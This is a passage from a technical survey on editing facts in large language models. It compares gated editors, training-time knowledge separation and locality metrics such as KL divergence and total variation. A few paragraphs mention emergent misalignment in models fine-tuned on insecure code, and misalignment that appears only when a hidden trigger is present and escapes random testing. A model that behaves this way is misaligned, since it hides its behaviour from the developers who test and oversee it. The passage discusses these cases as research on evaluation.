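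*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer design, MeG, which adds a single neuron to the model and generates new weights for it for each query. To build the gate, Wan and colleagues gave each edited question one of ten random labels and trained a classifier to predict the labels. The classifier's uncertainty is low for those questions and their rewordings, and high for others. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, MeG sets the neuron's weights to zero, which restores the original model.

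The table compares these methods with GRACE, WISE and MELO. MELO looks up small LoRA modules much as GRACE looks up stored outputs. Locality here is the share of unrelated prompts that still get the original answer.

| Method | Model | Edits | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Llama-2-7B | 1,000 zsRE | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| GRACE | Llama-2-7B | 2,000 CounterFact | 100% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
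| MELO | GPT-2 XL | 1,000 zsRE | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| MELO | GPT-2 XL | 2,000 CounterFact | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| WISE | Llama-2-7B | 1,000 zsRE | 77% | 72% | 100% |
| PENME | Llama-2-7B | 2,000 CounterFact | 100% | 90.6% | 86.9% |
| MeG | Llama-3-8B | 10,000 zsRE | 98.9% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| MeG | Llama-3-8B | 10,000 CounterFact | 98.5% | 46.1% | 61.0% |

The first GRACE result comes from Wang, Li and colleagues and the second from Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, who also tested MELO. GRACE's near-perfect locality on CounterFact means little, because its gate hardly ever opens for anything except the exact edited prompt. MELO's gate apparently opened for almost everything on zsRE and for almost nothing new on CounterFact. The results also depend on the setup, since Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues measured only 59% locality for GRACE on zsRE with the same model.

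MeG's extra neuron contributes nothing when its gate is shut, so every changed answer to an unrelated query must come from a false alarm, in which the gate opened. The false-alarm rate was therefore at least 15% on zsRE and 39% on CounterFact, which is at least 150 times the 0.1% in the invented example. MeG still preserved far more unrelated answers than the weight editors in the same test. On zsRE, the best weight editor kept 45% of them and the others kept at most 21%. On CounterFact, no weight editor kept more than 14%.

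Better embeddings may be only a partial fix. In tests by Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, models trained to compare meanings separated CounterFact's rewordings from its lookalikes almost perfectly. They did much worse when two descriptions shared most of their words but differed in an attribute or in who did what to whom. A gate built on such a model would probably distinguish Humphrey from Mike, but it might confuse "Who employs Watts Humphrey?" with "Whom does Watts Humphrey employ?"

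Edits can also interfere with each other. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving each edit its own subset of columns in an added matrix. The pattern of strongest activations determines the subset, so a rewording tends to select nearly the same columns. If a query's pattern overlaps too little with every stored one, MEMOIR switches the added matrix off. Edits can share the matrix without constantly overwriting each other, but whether unrelated queries are left unchanged still depends on the overlap threshold.

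### What a shut gate does to ripple effects

A gate that stays shut also blocks wanted changes. If the question "In which state does Watts Humphrey work?" doesn't open it, the model will still answer "Illinois". Even if the question does open the gate, the answer may be wrong. PENME, as tested, stores the new answer as a string, so it would answer "MIT" instead of naming a state.

SERAC can do better because its second model takes the edit as input and can reason about it. This model correctly answered 98.7% of hard questions within an edit's scope, such as those that follow from it logically. The scope classifier recognized only 85.5% of these questions as related to the edit, so detecting relevance was harder than answering correctly.

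*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem in models with a built-in lookup memory. The model they tested, LongCat-Flash-Lite, stores a vector for each short sequence of tokens and retrieves it whenever that sequence appears. EngramEdit changes only the vectors for sequences of two to four tokens that end with the subject's name. If each word were one token, the sequences for the Humphrey edit could include "Watts Humphrey" and "employs Watts Humphrey". The model's computation stays exactly the same on text that contains none of the edited sequences.

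This gate requires an exact match, so it has no threshold to tune, but the length of the sequences creates the same trade-off. The table shows results after 2,000 CounterFact edits. The unedited model scored 86.8 on unrelated questions.

| Edited sequences | Efficacy | Generality | Score on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens only | 68.9 | 57.8 | 87.4 |
| Two tokens only | 98.3 | 96.4 | 84.5 |
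| Two to four tokens | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| One to four tokens | 99.0 | 96.0 | 74.6 |

Short sequences appear in more rewordings of an edit but also in more unrelated text, so EngramEdit penalizes changes to short or common sequences. It also generates several rewordings of each edit in advance and changes the sequences that occur in them.

More than 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions occurred where the text activated an edited vector. The remaining errors are odd, because the rest of the model hadn't changed, but small numerical differences between runs might explain them. On zsRE, the edited model gave wrong answers to about one in eight of the unrelated questions it had previously got right, so even an exact-match gate can open fairly often for the wrong questions.

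Because the lookup happens at every token, text the model writes can also trigger an edit. For a question about "the founder of Paisley Park Records", the edited vectors for Prince stay inactive until the model writes his name, and then the model can use the new fact in the next step. On MQuAKE's two-step questions, accuracy was 9.5% when the model answered directly and 36.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. Accuracy fell to 15.1% on four-step questions, where the best earlier method reached 9.7%.

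### Separating knowledge during training

Developers who train their own model can separate one kind of knowledge from the rest before they need to edit it. Gradient routing does this by controlling which weights each training example may change. Wybitul and colleagues used a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) for their experiment on entanglement. In each of a model's 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. SGTM then handles training examples in three ways:

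- Biology articles run through the whole model but update only the reserved weights.
- For a random 10% of other articles, SGTM switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
- The other 90% of these articles train all the weights normally.

SGTM was originally meant to let developers remove the biology knowledge by deleting the reserved weights afterward. This makes the knowledge something like a removable module, but most non-biology articles also train the reserved weights, so deleting those weights can change the model's output on other subjects too.

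Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM only to vary the separation before applying ordinary unlearning, so they didn't delete anything. Each of their six models had 254 million parameters and trained on about 3.7 billion tokens, of which 3.7% were biology. They trained one model normally throughout and used SGTM on the other five for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps.

The separation also grew on three different measures computed on final-layer activations, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. Medicine, chemistry and earth science drifted away from the remaining subjects too, though much less. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that articles on these subjects contain unlabeled biology, and that the reserved weights absorbed some of it anyway. If so, SGTM can tolerate some labeling errors.

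They then applied three methods for unlearning biology, each with four to six settings and five random seeds. The methods received no information about how the models had been trained. The comparison below is at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, making perplexity about 1.5 times its original value.

| Unlearning method | Damage to retained subjects in the most separated models | Damage to neighboring subjects |
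|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower than in the normally trained model | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times lower, within the noise | Slightly lower, within the noise |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

The model with only 20% SGTM is an exception to the pattern for RMU, since it did about as well as the most separated ones. RMU did very little damage to retained subjects in any model, so a fourfold reduction is small in absolute terms. Weight divergence regularization doesn't train on biology at all, but pushes the weights away from their original values while training on the retained text. This may be why separation helped it least.

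Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may change more than entanglement. For example, it confines biology to a small group of weights and also separates biology's activations, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two reduced the damage. The models are also tiny by current standards.

Even if the result holds for large models, separating knowledge during training reduces the side effects of a later edit but doesn't eliminate them. The developer also has to know months or years ahead which knowledge might need to be removed.

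### Leaving the data out

A developer can also remove the unwanted material before training, so that the model has less to unlearn and needs no gate. Because there is then no original model whose behavior must stay the same, locality is judged by comparing the model with a second one trained on the full data.

The filter that selects the material is again a classifier. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would discard a million of every billion harmless documents. Losing a random thousandth of the data would hardly matter, but the filter's mistakes are likely to cluster in subjects close to the one being removed. The model may still learn some of the unwanted material from documents the filter misses.

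## How is locality measured, and what do the measurements miss?

Most locality tests check only whether an edited model still gives the right answers, so they can miss large changes in its behavior. Comparing its outputs directly with the original model's catches much more, but no sample of prompts can show that an edit leaves behavior unchanged on every other input.

### The standard tests

The simplest test is to ask the model factual questions unrelated to the edit. Liu and colleagues give the example "Who played Desmond Doss' father in Hacksaw Ridge?" The dataset's answer is Hugo Weaving, and a strict version of the test counts an answer only if the model writes exactly that string. The more common version uses teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and counts how often the model's most probable next token is the correct one. This version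 is much easier to pass because the earlier tokens can reveal the next one. For example, after "Illinois Institute of", a model will probably predict "Technology" whatever the question was.

The neighborhood score that Meng and colleagues introduced compares only the probabilities of the old and new answers. After the Humphrey edit, a model passes if it still assigns a higher probability to the Illinois Institute of Technology than to MIT as Mike's employer, even if it now assigns a higher probability to Stanford than to either. Meng and colleagues also combined this score with efficacy and generality in a harmonic mean, so a model with perfect efficacy and generality gets 75 out of 100 even if its neighborhood score is 50, the result of guessing.

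General benchmarks test broad abilities instead of particular facts. Jeong and colleagues averaged scores on five of them, covering mathematics, exam questions, open questions, sentiment and translation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 62.1 before editing and 60.8 after 3,000 CounterFact edits with an editor called UltraEdit, but only 6.4% of the edited model's predictions on unrelated CounterFact prompts matched the original model's.

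Dutta and colleagues point out that perplexity on ordinary text can hide changes in the same way as accuracy, because gains on some tokens cancel losses on others. Suppose a model gives two tokens of a text a probability of 0.4 each, and after an edit gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The product is 0.16 in both cases, so the perplexity stays at 2.5. Dutta and colleagues therefore distinguish capability metrics, which measure how good a model is, from distance metrics, which measure how far it has moved from the original. The standard tests above all measure capability, although locality depends on distance.

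### How well do the usual scores track damage?

Liu and colleagues first checked whether a model gives the dataset's answers before any edit. They let Llama-3-8B-Instruct freely answer 2,000 locality questions from zsRE and had another language model judge whether its answers agreed with the dataset's. Only about 33% did. For the other two thirds, the test compares the edited model with an answer that the original model didn't give.

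Even on the questions it answered correctly, the model wrote the exact expected string only 0.5% of the time. Under teacher forcing, the common version of the test, it scored 40.6% on these questions and 37.6% on the rest, so the score barely depends on whether the model knows the answer. CounterFact was better, with 51% agreement, but the model also passed the neighborhood test on 81.2% of the CounterFact questions it had answered incorrectly.

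They then made 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT, varying the strength $\lambda$ of the penalty that protects existing knowledge.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Exact-answer accuracy | Neighborhood score | Same most probable token as the original | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 21.3 | 89.3 | 100% | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2 | 89.7 | 95.4% | 0.015 |
| 150,000 | 23.8 | 89.2 | 86.5% | 0.127 |
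| 15,000 (the usual setting) | 23.4 | 87.7 | 76.8% | 0.431 |
| 1,500 | 23.1 | 87.2 | 74.3% | 0.539 |
| 150 | 23.0 | 87.1 | 74.1% | 0.552 |

Over four orders of magnitude, the two standard scores stayed within about 2.5 points, while agreement with the original model fell from 95% to 74%. Exact-answer accuracy was higher after every edit than before. The contrast was even greater on zsRE, where the teacher-forced score rose from 38.5 before editing to between 39.4 and 43.4, while agreement on the first token fell as low as 29.4%.

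On Llama, the neighborhood score put the five settings in the right order, and its only mistake was to rate the most strongly protected edit slightly above the unedited model. Its problem there is mainly that the differences are too small to notice. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 85.5 to 68.5 over the same range, again in the right order. The comparison somewhat favors KL divergence, because the reference is how far the edit shifts internal values, not how much knowledge the model loses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the penalty doesn't fully determine locality.

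### Ten editors compared

Liu and colleagues used the same measures to compare ten editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again after 2,000 edits. Eight are MEMIT and its relatives. The other two are WISE, which uses a gate, and RLEdit, which trains a separate network to produce the weight changes. The usual score in the table is the neighborhood score for CounterFact and teacher-forced accuracy for zsRE. "Agreement" is the share of unrelated prompts for which the model's most probable first token stayed the same after the edits.

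| Editor | CounterFact: efficacy | Usual score | KL | Agreement | zsRE: usual score | KL | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.6 | 89.3 | 0 | 100% | 38.6 | 0 | 100% |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 0.09 | 97.7% | 39.3 | 1.75 | 53.1% |
| RECT | 96.8 | 87.9 | 0.42 | 76.9% | 43.3 | 0.58 | 46.6% |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 0.43 | 76.8% | 43.3 | 0.59 | 46.0% |
| PRUNE | 97.5 | 87.8 | 0.43 | 76.8% | 43.3 | 0.59 | 46.2% |
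| NAMET | 97.4 | 87.7 | 0.43 | 76.8% | 43.7 | 0.61 | 44.1% |
| EMMET | 99.8 | 87.3 | 0.54 | 74.4% | 42.7 | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 0.63 | 71.2% | 45.3 | 0.92 | 32.6% |
| AdaEdit | 99.0 | 84.1 | 1.09 | 62.4% | 48.0 | 2.19 | 13.8% |
| PMET | 99.2 | 83.9 | 1.15 | 61.2% | 47.8 | 2.29 | 13.1% |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 49.2 | 5.62 | 2.6% | 36.7 | 3.51 | 1.7% |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit have similar neighborhood scores, 87.7 and 87.2, but their KL divergences are 0.43 and 0.63. This is consistent with AlphaEdit's null space being only approximate. The discrepancy is larger for RLEdit, which changed the first token on more than 98% of the unrelated zsRE questions, although its usual score there is just two points below the unedited model's.

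AdaEdit and PMET score highest on the usual zsRE metrics but cause some of the largest changes in behavior. A likely reason for these changes is that 2,000 short question-and-answer edits also teach the model to answer briefly. With both editors, the share of exactly matching answers rose from 0.2% to about 10%. If the model did learn to answer briefly, part of the low agreement comes from a new style of answering rather than lost knowledge. A change in style is still a side effect, but a developer would want to know whether the edits had changed the model's style or removed knowledge.

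WISE looks very local on CounterFact largely because it edited so little. Its efficacy was 18.0%, compared with 7.6% for the unedited model, and on zsRE the figures were 40.6% and 38.1%. Its developers reported 77% after 1,000 edits to another model, so this setup may not suit it. Hakimi and colleagues found a clearer example when they applied only the first 20 of REVS's updates for each of 100 memorized passages. Perplexity rose by just 0.001, but 99.3% of the passages were still recoverable.

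Liu and colleagues also argue that editors should rank similarly by locality on both datasets. The rank correlation between datasets was 0.97 for agreement on the first token and 0.75 for KL divergence, but only 0.28 for exact-answer accuracy. They report a correlation of −0.09 for the usual scores, but this is weaker evidence because it compares the neighborhood score on one dataset with teacher-forced accuracy on the other.

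Liu and colleagues made all these edits in a single batch to keep another source of error out of a study of metrics. Each step of sequential editing changes the keys of existing knowledge, while editors usually keep using the keys from the first step. But using a single batch makes the editors look much better than they would in sequential use. With 2,000 edits in batches of 100, the AlphaEdit developers had measured neighborhood scores of only 67.9 for AlphaEdit and 51.6 for MEMIT.

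### Comparing outputs has limits too

KL divergence compares whole distributions, but its size means little to most readers. Liu and colleagues therefore add top-$k$ overlap. If $A$ is the set of the $k$ most probable next tokens before the edit and $B$ the same set afterward, the overlap is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{k}.$$

If four of the five most probable tokens are the same, the top-5 overlap is 80%. The measure doesn't account for the order or probabilities of tokens within the top five, so it can be 100% even if "Illinois" and "Massachusetts" have swapped places at the top. With $k=1$, it is agreement on the most probable token.

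Liu and colleagues computed both measures only at the first token of the answer. If a model starts its answer with "Mike works at the" and then names the employer, an edit could change the employer and leave the first token's distribution almost unchanged. Jeong and colleagues measured KL divergence throughout the prompt and the answer, and found that the ranking of editors depended on the position. Before the answer began, UltraEdit had a higher divergence on unrelated prompts than ordinary fine-tuning of one matrix (3.2 versus 2.5), but within the answer its divergence was much lower (4.5 versus 10.1).

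An average also doesn't show how divergence is spread across tokens. Suppose one edited model diverges from the original by 0.01 at every token, and another diverges by 1 at one token in a hundred and not at all elsewhere. Both have an average divergence of 0.01. But the chance that a token changes grows roughly as the square root of the divergence at that token, so the first model changes about ten times as many tokens, though the second model's changes are more drastic.

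Total variation avoids much of this. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|,$$

and it converts almost directly into changed tokens. In Felicio's compressed and disturbed models, the share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases. When Felicio compared compressed models across different texts and original models, KL divergence gave the lower value to the one that had changed more tokens in 11% of cases, and total variation in 1%. The comparison covered pairs whose shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. An edit pushes the model in a chosen direction, so the ratio might differ for edits.

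KL divergence is hard to compute accurately for edits that change almost nothing, because the true value shrinks toward zero while rounding errors stay about the same size. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the software library PyTorch on pairs of distributions with true divergences from $10^{-15}$ to 1. With 32-bit numbers and probabilities as targets, 35% to 70% of the summed results from its standard loss function were off by at least 1%. The library can also return zero for distributions that differ, or a negative value, though a true KL divergence is never negative. Calculating the divergence directly from the model's raw scores with a more stable formula avoids most of the error. These errors don't matter at a divergence of 0.4, but a developer who wants to confirm that a shut gate changes nothing should compare the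 output numbers directly.

Software conventions can also make published values incomparable. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) proposed KL divergence as a locality measure and reported 0.000018 for one set of ROME edits. KL divergence is defined as a sum over the vocabulary, and this value is too small to be that sum. In the same test, the average gap between the probabilities of the correct answer and the new answer changed by 0.23, which by Pinsker's inequality requires a divergence of at least 0.026. The published figure is probably an average over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, in which case the sum would be about 0.9.

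Some researchers now report the newer measures. Huang and colleagues give KL divergence and top-$k$ overlap alongside the usual score, and their joint optimization method changed unrelated outputs least on both datasets. *MuEdit* (2026) still defines locality as accuracy on unrelated samples. It also uses "specificity" to mean efficacy, although the term is elsewhere a synonym for locality, so readers can't compare scores by name alone.

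### Which prompts go into the test?

A better measure doesn't help if the test prompts don't bring out the damage. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put the edited statement in front of CounterFact's neighborhood prompts. After an edit to the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language, for example, the test prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". These are the neighborhood scores of GPT-J after single edits:

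| Model | Ordinary prompt | Edited statement in front |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83 | 63 |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The added sentence also causes errors in the unedited model, perhaps because models tend to repeat recent words. But it increases ROME's deficit relative to the unedited model from 4 points to 30 and MEMIT's from 1 to 23, while fine-tuning's grows only from 4 to 9. MEMIT therefore has the smallest deficit on the ordinary prompts, and fine-tuning has the smallest on the longer ones. The longer prompts matter in practice because a conversation that mentions the edited subject may go on to other subjects.

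The average score on a broad test hides damage near an edit's target because few of the test's prompts are near it. If 10 of 1,000 test questions concern closely related facts and an edit breaks half of them, the score falls by only half a percentage point. Hakimi and colleagues avoided this by giving each edit its own set of test prompts, which they call same-token contexts, and found damage that benchmarks had missed. But these contexts include only predictions that the original model got right, so they can't reveal a change from one wrong answer to another.

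An average over different behaviors can be just as misleading. Domingues and colleagues compared their eight-part test of fine-tuned models with the eight questions that many studies of emergent misalignment use. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, but their discrimination score had increased by 0.18 on a scale where 1 is the worst. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behavior.

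### How much can a sample rule out?

Even a well-chosen test covers only some of the other inputs. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, drawn independently from the same population as real requests, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing none would be

$$0.997^{1000}\approx 5\%.$$

If about 1,000 tests produce no failures, the developer can rule out failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after $n$ tests without a failure is about $3/n$. In ten million requests, a rate of 0.3% means 30,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need three million tests without a failure. Software can compare two models' outputs on that many short prompts, but judging which changes matter is much harder at that scale.

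The calculation also assumes that test prompts resemble real ones. This assumption fails most severely when a change depends on a trigger, as with the misalignment that some fine-tuned models show only in certain contexts. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including it. But an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt, so its rarity in ordinary use offers little protection.

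Developers can get more out of each test prompt by measuring how close the model comes to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They therefore estimated the probability $p$ that each query produces a given bad output, even if it hadn't done so in a single try. They converted each probability into a score,

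$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line predicts the worst query in a larger set. Forecasts for 90,000 queries from only 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases.

A developer could run such a forecast before and after a safety patch to see whether the patch made rare dangerous answers more likely. But across all their settings, Jones and colleagues underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The method can't reveal a trigger if the sample contains no sign of it.

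### Baselines and controls

A locality score means little without the unedited model's score on the same prompts. The neighborhood score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 89.3 before any edit, so a result of 87 doesn't mean that the edit damaged 13% of facts. Domingues and colleagues also adjust for how much worse a behavior could have become. If $r$ is its rate before fine-tuning and $r'$ its rate afterward, they report

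$$\frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

The score divides each increase by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. This makes behaviors with different starting rates easier to compare, but it can make a modest increase in an already common behavior look large. The paper therefore reports the raw differences too.

Comparing the unedited model with itself also helps distinguish rounding effects from the effects of an edit. Models often compute their scores with 16-bit numbers, which are so coarse that two tokens can tie for the highest score. Felicio found such ties at a median of 1.16% of positions. Almost any disturbance can break a tie, so if a developer sees 1% of tokens change after an edit, the cause may be rounding rather than a side effect of the edit.

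For unlearning, a model retrained without the deleted data shows how much loss was unavoidable. For fine-tuning, the control is a model trained on the same prompts with harmless answers. If it changes as much as the model trained on harmful answers, the harmful content didn't cause the change. Domingues and colleagues also measure general ability separately, because a model that has become worse at everything may give more false or biased answers without a change in its aims. Of their eight models, Ministral-3-14B had the largest increase in bad behavior, but it also lost 6.7 points on ability tests, so they treat part of its result as uncertain.

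Comparing an edit with a random one of the same size can show whether the choice of direction or location mattered. When Hakimi and colleagues applied the same number of updates to random neurons, every memorized passage remained recoverable, compared with 24.5% of passages when they updated the neurons they had selected. Random edits can also serve as a control for side effects. Felicio found that compression changes about as many tokens as random weight noise with the same KL divergence. An edit that changed many more tokens than such noise would be pushing the model toward particular wrong answers.

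### What a sound locality report would contain

A sound report would fix the groups of test prompts before the edit and state which answers should change. For the Humphrey edit, they could include:

| Group | Example | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | Who employs Watts Humphrey? | MIT |
| Consequences | In which state does Watts Humphrey work? | Massachusetts |
| Same subject, other facts | Where was Watts Humphrey born? | As before |
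| Other subject, same wording | Where does Mike work? | As before |
| Other subject, new answer | Where did Buzz Aldrin earn his doctorate? | As before |
| Edited statement in front | Watts Humphrey works at MIT. Mike works at | As the unedited model completes the same text |
| Ordinary use | A random sample of real requests | As before |
| Safety | Requests that the model should refuse | As before |

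An evaluation should report the result and the number of prompts separately for each group. If none of the 1,000 prompts in a group fails, the report could state an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate for prompts of that kind, but not for others. For groups that should stay the same, it would give the total variation or KL divergence over whole answers, the share of answers whose meaning changed, and the worst cases as well as the average. Someone should read the worst cases, because you can't tell from a number alone whether an answer was reworded or became dangerous.

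The report would also give efficacy and generality alongside locality, because an edit that does nothing would score well on locality alone. It would give the number of edits the model had received, how they were batched and their order, and include results from tests repeated as edits accumulate. It would also include results from the same tests on the unedited model, on a model given a random edit of equal size and, if the developer can afford it, on a retrained model.

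For a gated edit, the developer can replace much of this testing with a check that the edited and original models give identical outputs whenever the gate is shut. The developer still has to measure how often the gate opens for each group of prompts, and what the model does when the gate opens by mistake.
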